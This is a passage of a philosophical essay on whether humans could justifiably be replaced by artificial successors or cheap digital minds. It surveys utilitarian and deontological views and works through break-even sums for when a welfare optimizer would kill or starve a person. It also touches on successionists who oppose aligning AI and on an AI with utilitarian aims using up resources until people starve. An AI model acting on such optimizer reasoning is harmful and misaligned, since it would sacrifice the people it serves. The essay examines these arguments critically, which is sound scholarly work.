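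Another online essay, *Why I am not a successionist*, relies on partiality. The writer prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with kinder and happier people. Shiller would not ask her to do either. In a closer case, her relatives would freely choose to raise artificial children, and she might well be sorry if they did. Shiller would compare this attachment to biases in favour of our own sex or race. Yet most people think it is fine to love one's own family more than a happier family next door. Such partiality permits people not to step aside, and Shiller never denies that they may have this permission.

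### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça start from the judgement that human extinction would be a great loss, and hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They propose artificial successors as a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction unavoidable. No human being would then have to die to make room for the successors, since the people would die anyway. The successors therefore cannot justify those deaths, just as a cub that would have been born anyway could not justify shooting the lynx.

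Lavazza and Vilaça take their picture of the successors from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which the mother of a sick girl hopes that a robot can become her daughter if the girl dies. Robots would learn the voices, tastes, memories and affections of particular people, but would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would still keep part of what is valuable about us, because they could act well towards one another, preserve and extend our knowledge, and perhaps one day restart sentient life from chemicals.

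The philosopher Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world of unconscious successors would be worth much. He thinks few of us would choose to live extra years as sleepwalkers, even if we wrote great novels or played brilliant chess without being aware of it. His example is strong because it keeps every ability that Lavazza and Vilaça give the successors and removes only experience. A hedonist would go further and say that such a world contains nothing of value unless its inhabitants manage to restart sentient life. Erler concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, which is what Shiller assumes.

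Erler also objects that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. A superintelligent machine that threatened humanity might also interfere with the successors, and a network of friendly machines able to stop it could presumably have saved us too. In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that people can work on preventing extinction while also creating successors as insurance. They also suggest hybrid successors, which might come closer to consciousness by combining electronics with human brain organoids (small structures of brain tissue grown in a laboratory).

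Some philosophers believe that a person survives if enough of their memories, beliefs and desires carry on in the right way. If a conscious artificial being could continue a person in this sense, the species might disappear while its members lived on, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction. *Eigenism* (2026) applies a similar idea to artificial minds, holding that their survival depends on whether a core structure of information carries forward, not on any particular chip. A person who survives in this way has not been replaced, so the replaceability argument does not apply. But Lavazza and Vilaça explain, in reply to their critic Walter Glannon, that they propose teaching an artificial system human dispositions and knowledge, not moving anyone's mind into a machine. A robot taught to behave like Ann seems more like a replacement for her, as Bella is, than a continuation of her.

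Someone would also have to decide what the successors should be like. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to copy the young, exclude criminals, or favour artists with rich inner lives, and they doubt that a society of kind and submissive Klaras would be the best one. They suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning system, perhaps after a democratic vote. They admit that its data and designers could be biased. Somebody would also still have to specify what counts as flourishing. Shiller needs an answer to this too, because he assumes we will recognise an optimal life when we design one.

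### Whether a peaceful ending would be bad

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, asked in 2025 whether it would be bad if a superintelligence ended our species. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or involuntary early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is also bad, because of the happiness, art and knowledge that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

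Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments, not to have children. Nobody suffers or dies early, so nothing bad happens on equivalence views, but on further-loss views the loss is still enormous. Shiller's proposal adds artificial beings to this scenario. On equivalence views there is still nothing bad about it, but there is also no reason to carry it out, since the absence of future people harms nobody. On further-loss views, the verdict depends on whether the successors would carry on what matters. Shiller's argument therefore requires that the future matter for more than the sake of people already alive, and that human beings not be essential to what makes it matter.

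Torres points out that some writers use "humanity" for any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even if they are machines. In that sense Shiller's proposal would not lead to human extinction. But this definition does not settle whether the disappearance of our species would be a loss. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and much of what people value, such as singing, dancing, family celebrations and jokes, consists of things human beings do together. Artificial beings might have songs and jokes of their own, but someone who values ours could still reasonably regret their disappearance.

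Torres leans towards an equivalence view but warns that a last generation might suffer in a special way from knowing that nobody will follow. The last humans in Shiller's scenario would know that artificial successors will follow them, but any consolation would depend on whether they see those successors as their heirs.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres reviews too little of the literature, relies on imagined machines, and links the paper Vilaça wrote with Lavazza to "digital eugenics". Torres had elsewhere described digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça answers that he and Lavazza never argued for that, and considered successors only for a case in which extinction was already coming. This is largely fair, but he and Lavazza briefly raise the idea that, if people could create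 artificial consciousness, they might replace humanity to achieve a more just and less violent society. They set the idea aside as technically out of reach and ethically contested, but don't say that it would be wrong.

### People who want successors now

Some people in the technology industry hold a bolder view, that artificial systems could become our moral superiors and that it is therefore wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls these people successionists and describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. According to the newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

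Shiller's argument supports this view less than it may seem to. He assumes that people will choose what their successors are like and will know how to produce good lives without our vices. A species that gave up control before it could do this would risk leaving successors who are cruel or who feel nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that even successionists who explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction remain open to digital species replacing humanity. It treats this as a danger because such an ideology could persuade people to stop setting their own goals. This danger does not refute the philosophical argument, but it is a reason to ask who would make the choice that Shiller leaves to "us".

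Each side can also explain away the other's beliefs. Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence will resist his conclusion. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people find the risks of artificial intelligence painful to think about, and that ideologies presenting our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve that discomfort. Either explanation could be true of many people, but neither shows whether a world of happy artificial beings would be better than one that still had people in it.

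## Digital minds that cost less to create than people cost to keep alive

Shiller's successors can take over peacefully because the last humans choose to make way for them and then die of old age. Anyone who refused would still need food, housing and energy that could support other lives instead. This matters less when those other lives are human, because a new person needs at least as many resources as an existing one. Digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences, could need far fewer. If so, keeping one person alive might mean going without thousands of other good lives.

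Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explored this possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. His "utility monster" gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think that people may one day be able to build such beings, and that their arrival could be wonderful or disastrous depending on how people prepare.

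### How a mind could get more from less

The simplest way to create a digital mind is to copy an existing one, which takes only hardware, so a digital population could grow as much within a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware to eventually cost much less than supporting a human brain and body, and a digital mind would not fall ill or need a house. They imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

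Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might also think thousands of times faster than a person. It could then experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think the benefit it gets from living longer should be measured by the time it experiences.

Digital minds might also be happier than people. Evolution made our pleasures depend on hunger and libido, and it made us bored with whatever we have too much of. It may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers would not have to copy any of this, and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

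If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, designers could create minds that are very easy to please. A mind might want only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button once. Minds with stronger preferences than ours are harder to make sense of, because there is no agreed scale for comparing how strong preferences are in different minds. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that digital minds could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and fewer moral failings than people do. They add that it would be a coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced the most welfare for their cost.

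*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the ease of copying digital minds shows only that together they might produce most of the world's welfare, not that any one of them would use resources efficiently. It finds little evidence that they would be cheap to maintain, beyond the expectation that hardware prices will keep falling. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might also get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods could not.

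The replaceability argument does not depend on all nine of the advantages that Shulman and Bostrom list. A digital mind only as happy as a person would still be a super-beneficiary if it cost a hundredth as much to maintain.

### Whether anyone would be there

The case depends on whether a computer can be conscious, and Shulman and Bostrom assume in a footnote that it can. They state their position more fully in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), where they hold that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the system carries out the right computations. But they also say it is "not obvious" whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

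Their principle against discrimination doesn't settle the matter either. It holds that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The critic observes that someone can accept this and still believe that nothing without biological neurons is conscious. On that belief, no digital mind would have the same experience as a person, so the principle would never apply to one.

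Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and that somebody will create one by 2050 at 50 per cent. Assuming the first one arrives by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its arrival. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with over a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much in the first decade, so they seem to have expected the total to grow mainly through an increase in the number of minds.

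These are guesses, and nobody knows how to test them. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented in their sample. The respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking so. If the lives were bad, then on the total view every new mind would be a loss.

A preference utilitarian might think that a digital mind need not be conscious for its preferences to count. Shulman and Bostrom say that we can attribute preferences to a machine without making controversial assumptions about what it feels. But *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that philosophers disagree about whether strong desires without conscious experience would give a digital mind a strong claim to welfare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that regulation should not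 wait for agreement about which systems are conscious, because agreement is unlikely.

How to count copies is also uncertain. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. *Eigenism* instead treats shutting down 999 of a thousand identical copies as closer to closing browser tabs than to killing a thousand people. If that is right, copying one blissful mind a thousand times presumably doesn't create a thousand people's worth of good either. But copies become distinct as they gather their own memories, so designers may only need to give them different lives to avoid this problem.

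### The break-even price

Suppose all these doubts are resolved in favour of digital minds, and a welfare optimizer controls the resources that keep a person alive. A welfare optimizer is an agent that uses its resources to produce the most welfare. Keeping the person alive takes resources *c* and produces welfare *w*. Creating and running a new digital mind takes resources *k* and produces welfare *v*. Killing the person carries a fixed penalty *D* for anything bad about the killing beyond the lost welfare, such as thwarting the person's wish to live.

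1. Killing the person frees *c*, which pays for *c*/*k* new minds.
2. Those minds yield *cv*/*k* units of welfare.
3. The killing costs *w* + *D*.
4. So the optimizer kills the person when *cv*/*k* is greater than *w* + *D*.
5. That is the same as saying that *k* is less than *cv*/(*w* + *D*).

If *c* is 100, *w* is 10 and *v* is 1, each new mind has a tenth of a person's welfare. With no penalty, the optimizer replaces the person once a new mind costs less than 10. With a penalty of 1,000, it does so only once a new mind costs less than 100/1,010, or about 0.099.

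| Penalty for killing | Replacement pays when a new mind costs less than | Minds needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000,010 |

If the price of a digital mind halved every two years, raising the penalty from a thousand to a million would protect the person for only about twenty more years. No finite penalty would protect the person permanently if the price kept halving.

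The price of a digital mind could stop falling, since every computation uses some energy and matter. If a mind could never cost less than 0.01, any penalty of 9,990 or more would be enough in this example. But nobody knows where the limit lies, and the welfare of each mind might keep rising after its price stopped falling. A person could also delay the break-even point by living more cheaply. At an upkeep of 10 instead of 100, the break-even price falls to about 0.0099.

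In *Practical Ethics*, the replaceability argument does not justify killing the lynx or the duck, because killing them does not make room for another animal. That exception does not protect a person living beside a welfare optimizer, because killing her would always free food and energy that the optimizer could use for something else.

Doubt about machine consciousness lowers the price at which a welfare optimizer would replace people with digital minds, but it doesn't rule out replacement. An optimizer that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the new minds are conscious can multiply *v* by a tenth, which lowers the threshold from 0.099 to 0.0099. This treats a mistake about consciousness as an ordinary risk, although if the optimizer had replaced everyone and was wrong, nobody would be left to have any welfare. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes would not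 take that risk, but an optimizer that maximizes expected welfare would.

### Ann and two thousand new minds

Suppose the person is Ann, the painter. As before, her remaining life holds 10 units and her thwarted wants count as a debit of 1,000. The price of a digital mind has fallen to 0.05, so her upkeep would pay for 2,000 of them. They would be happy, and their few wants would be easy to satisfy.

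| View | Is killing Ann to create them justified? | Price below which it is |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, counting only happiness | Yes, by 1,990 | 10 |
| Singer's mixed theory, if the two values trade off | Yes, by 990 | 0.099 |
| Debit view | No | None |
| Wants have lexical priority over happiness | No | None |
| Prior-existence view | No | None |
| Constraint against killing | No, even though the world would be better | None, if the constraint is absolute |

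Singer's mixed theory gives exactly the break-even condition, because Ann's wants serve as the fixed penalty. He may have been thinking of unusual cases when he accepted that a much better life could justify a killing, but cheap digital minds would make such cases common.

Minds that are easy to please also change McMahan's dilemma, which assumed that every newcomer would have some unmet wants, making it wrong to create people if wants have lexical priority. A digital mind that wanted only fourteen stars would have no unmet wants, so creating it would be permissible, and good if it was happy. A utilitarian who held this view would not kill Ann. They would also think it wrong to have human children, setting aside the parents' wants, and right to create digital minds instead. The human species would then end much as Shiller proposed, but without his assurance that the successors had worthwhile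 lives, since it is hard to see how a mind that wanted only fourteen stars would have much of a life.

The prior-existence view gives no reason to create digital minds, and it gives a reason not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar view and cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating superior beings partly because they would have stronger claims than ours. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict form of this view because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The critic replies that someone can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting that an act is good only if it benefits someone in particular. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it still faces the non-identity problem.

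Some defenders of the asymmetry about having children say that we have no reason to fill the future with happiness, but that we must make sure the future as a whole isn't worse than nothing. If digital minds or other beings are going to suffer on a large scale, this view could require creating a great many happy ones to outweigh the suffering, even though its defenders see no value in extra happy lives.

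### Once the minds exist

The debit view, lexical priority and the prior-existence view all protect Ann from minds that nobody has made yet, but not from 2,000 minds that a company has already made for its own reasons. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications about possible beings then "drop away", because the digital minds exist and count like everybody else.

Suppose these minds are persons in Singer's sense. Each needs 0.05 to keep running, and there is only enough for them or for Ann. If a digital person's wish to live is as strong as hers, each digital death loses 1 + 1,000 units and Ann's death loses 10 + 1,000. Saving the digital minds is then better whenever *k* is less than *c*(*v* + *D*)/(*w* + *D*), which with the same figures is 100 × 1,001/1,010, or about 99.1. Before the minds existed, a utilitarian would have chosen them only if each cost less than about a thousandth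 of what Ann costs, but now each need only cost slightly less than she does.

Singer used the desire to live to protect persons, but here it mostly favours the digital minds, because there are 2,000 such desires against one. If the digital minds were merely conscious, with no penalty for letting them die, they would be favoured only if they cost less than 0.099. Singer's distinction between persons and other beings therefore still matters, but it favours whichever persons cost least to keep alive.

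A single digital mind can produce the same result if it runs fast enough. If an existing mind could use Ann's resources to live through 2,000 extra years, no one has to create a new one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this makes speed especially important for people who care only about those who already exist.

Digital persons could in turn be replaced by cheaper ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a deleted digital mind can be replaced at once with a copy of the newest edition, whereas a human baby takes nine months to be born and years to grow up. Owners could thus profit by constantly deleting obsolete minds. Many digital minds would live only briefly despite being mature and able to live for a very long time, and Shulman and Bostrom think this might give them an especially strong claim to help. They add that an invader who replaces a digital population and keeps the hardware takes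 over its production, whereas massacring a human population destroys its production.

The break-even condition protects digital persons better than it protects Ann, at least against a welfare optimizer. Deleting one frees only 0.05, so with a penalty of 1,000 the next generation would have to cost less than about 0.00005 each. A digital person is nearly 2,000 times harder to replace than Ann because it uses so little. However, a profit-seeking owner has no reason to count the penalty.

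Designers could also remove the penalty by making minds that don't care whether they go on living. Like a person who no longer cares about living, such a mind would be replaceable on Singer's account, even if it could do everything a human adult can do. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation, because its makers may have engineered the approval. A contented digital worker with no wish to go on living is a harder case. Nobody has made it miserable or thwarted any want it has, but its designers made it indifferent to survival so that deleting it would carry no penalty.

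*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests rules against this sort of design, which would require that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say when they want to leave their circumstances. It also discusses rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take power.

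### Stopping the food supply

The welfare optimizer can let Ann die by no longer paying for her food and heating, and spend the money on digital minds. If the penalty of 1,000 applies only to killing, it doesn't apply here, and the break-even price rises from 0.099 to 10. An optimizer would never incur the penalty if it could avoid it by waiting, so a rule against killing might change how Ann dies without saving her life.

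If the penalty stands for her thwarted wish to live, it applies however she dies, since starvation thwarts that wish as surely as a bullet does. A preference utilitarian therefore needs no further argument to apply it when upkeep is withdrawn. But if the penalty stands for what is wrong with the act of killing, whether it applies depends on whether withdrawing upkeep is an act of that kind.

Ordinary judgments about whether cutting off someone's resources counts as killing vary from case to case. If someone stops sending money to a distant stranger and the stranger dies as a result, they have let the stranger die. If someone breaks into Ann's house every week and takes her groceries until she starves, they have killed her, just as a poisoner would have. A doctor who turns off a ventilator at the patient's request is doing something different from an intruder who turns it off to steal it.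 Who owned the resources and whether the victim had a claim to them seem to matter as much as the physical act.

McMahan's constraint covers harming as well as killing, so it would forbid taking Ann's groceries, but it is less clear whether it would forbid outbidding her for them. Shulman and Bostrom describe how digital minds could multiply until wages fell towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a person to live on. In that scenario nobody attacks Ann, but she can no longer earn enough to eat by selling her paintings, because digital minds that cost almost nothing to run can produce paintings too.

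They say a simple utilitarian would have us transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful, but that many ethical theories deny this. Deontologists often hold that giving away everything you own is admirable but not required, and that nobody may give away what belongs to someone else. These principles protect people who own enough to live on. Someone who depends on a wage, a pension or a relative needs a different principle, such as a right to be helped to stay alive and not just left alone.

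Shulman and Bostrom use a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, to show how hard such a right would be to honour. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and keep multiplying, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, it would fund another year of life for a digital mind rather than another day for a human.

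The critic objects that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and few people consider this unfair. A government could similarly pay humans more than digital minds. This works as long as there is enough for everyone. When there is not, giving a person 100 units means leaving 2,000 digital minds with nothing, and we cannot judge whether that is fair by comparing it to disability benefits. The government would also have to limit how many new minds anyone could create.

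### Killing everyone and replacing them

In *The world destruction argument* (2019), the philosopher Simon Knutsson extends the question from killing one victim to killing everyone. He begins with a standard objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have said that this view would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so. Many of these critics prefer ordinary utilitarianism, but Knutsson argues that it faces cases that are at least as bad.

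In one thought experiment, Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every human being, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total well-being would end up slightly higher than otherwise. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims have abolished suffering, and someone kills them to make way for beings whose total well-being is slightly higher. Total utilitarianism implies that both killings would be right. Knutsson quotes a similar argument that the American philosopher Dale Jamieson described in 1984, and says that academic writers have barely mentioned it since.

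One reply is that being replaced might not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans making way for wiser and happier beings, and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson argues that killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, is much easier to justify than killing to add more happiness. A total utilitarian would answer that failing to add happiness is as bad as allowing an equal amount of suffering. The case for killing Ann requires this claim, which most people don't believe.

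Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson agrees that utilitarians have strong reasons to compromise with other people. A plan to replace everyone could also fail and lose the future it was meant to secure, so he finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by utilitarian standards. Still, he doubts that the possibility is far-fetched. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and he thinks an engineered plague that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to carry out. Advanced AI is one of the likelier causes of human extinction, and the one most likely to replace us with other sentient beings. He suggests that a system with utilitarian aims might largely ignore us and use up resources so that we starve, which would be a larger-scale withdrawal of upkeep.

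Knutsson points out that Hare's firm rules against killing would not change what the theory implies here either. He adds that if so much well-being were at stake, it would probably be best for at least one person, perhaps a president or company head, to be prepared to break them. A utilitarian could reply that this is a reason to stop anyone from gaining that much power, and for utilitarians to give it up in advance.

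Knutsson wants critics to stop treating mass killing as a special problem for negative utilitarians, but he does not conclude that people should reject utilitarian theories altogether. He holds that positive well-being does not exist, and that what we call pleasure is only relief or the absence of trouble. If so, even the most blissful digital mind has a *v* of zero, and no price is low enough to make replacing Ann worthwhile. But like the debit view, this position gives no reason to prefer a world with people in it to an empty one, and it does not rule out killing Ann to spare her the troubles she has left.

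### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom favour sharing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They suggest that for humans it might be more than 90 per cent as good as getting everything, because an economy of digital minds would be enormously rich. The critic objects that they don't explain the 90 per cent figure. Shulman and Bostrom presumably mean that once people are very well off, further wealth adds little to their lives.

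A utilitarian who was certain of the total view would still choose the second option, because even 0.01 per cent of such an economy could support a vast number of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise because we might be wrong about ethics, because people hold different values, and because it makes conflict less likely. These reasons apply to people deciding now, while humans still have the power to bargain, and they may not persuade a welfare optimizer later on.

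The compromise would therefore need something to keep it in place. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people could create a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve it. They admit that designing someone's loyalties in advance is troubling, and that we would object if parents did it by changing their children's genes. But they point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default. They also defend limits on reproduction by imagining that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any society would regulate that, so regulating the copying of digital minds need not be discrimination.

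This compromise is practical and doesn't change the theory. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong, who accepts that utility monsters should not displace us, looked for a theory on which only welfare matters but replacing humanity would still be worse. He assumes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare. On the total view, swapping one human for ten of them makes the world better, and so does each further swap until no humans are left. The average view has the same result, because each swap also raises average welfare. So does ordinary prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, because ten very happy newcomers still add more value than one human does.

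Hong proposes group prioritarianism, which gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. To score a world, one adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function such as the square root to each total, and adds the results. An extra unit of welfare therefore adds less to the score the more welfare a group already has. The table shows the share of resources that humans should get on this view if there are only two groups.

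| Welfare super-beneficiaries get from a unit of resources, compared with humans | Human share, using square roots | Human share, using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 50% |

With square roots and a ratio of 10,000, the theory gives exactly the division that Shulman and Bostrom guessed. Unlike the fixed penalty, it never reduces the human share to zero, however cheap digital minds become, because each remaining unit of human welfare becomes more valuable as that share shrinks.

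The share could still become too small to help many people. If the only resources were those that now support eight billion humans, 0.1 per cent would support about eight million. The logarithm would leave humans a much larger share, but Hong gives no independent reason to prefer it, and choosing a function because it saves us looks like assuming the conclusion.

The results also depend on how one divides individuals into groups. If everyone is a group of one, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all sentient beings form a single group, it becomes the total view. Shulman and Bostrom say that digital minds might differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. If digital minds formed 99 groups, the logarithm would give humans 1 per cent of resources instead of 50. Hong suggests that a division into groups matters when it helps to explain large differences in welfare,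 and that we should test any such division against our judgments about how to share resources.

Hong also considers a small group of extremely well-off royals living beside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. With a function that flattens quickly enough, adding one more royal whose life is just okay can be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger group. He accepts that his theory can have strange results like this, and says that sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival. He also holds that we cannot compare worlds that contain different groups. This means that we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries in the first place, but also that dividing one group into two by oppressing some of its members makes things neither better nor worse.

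Group prioritarianism protects the human group's share of welfare, regardless of which humans have it. Hong assumes for simplicity that we add up welfare within each group. If someone painlessly killed Ann and Bella was born in her place with an equally good life, the human total would stay the same, so the theory would give no reason against the killing.
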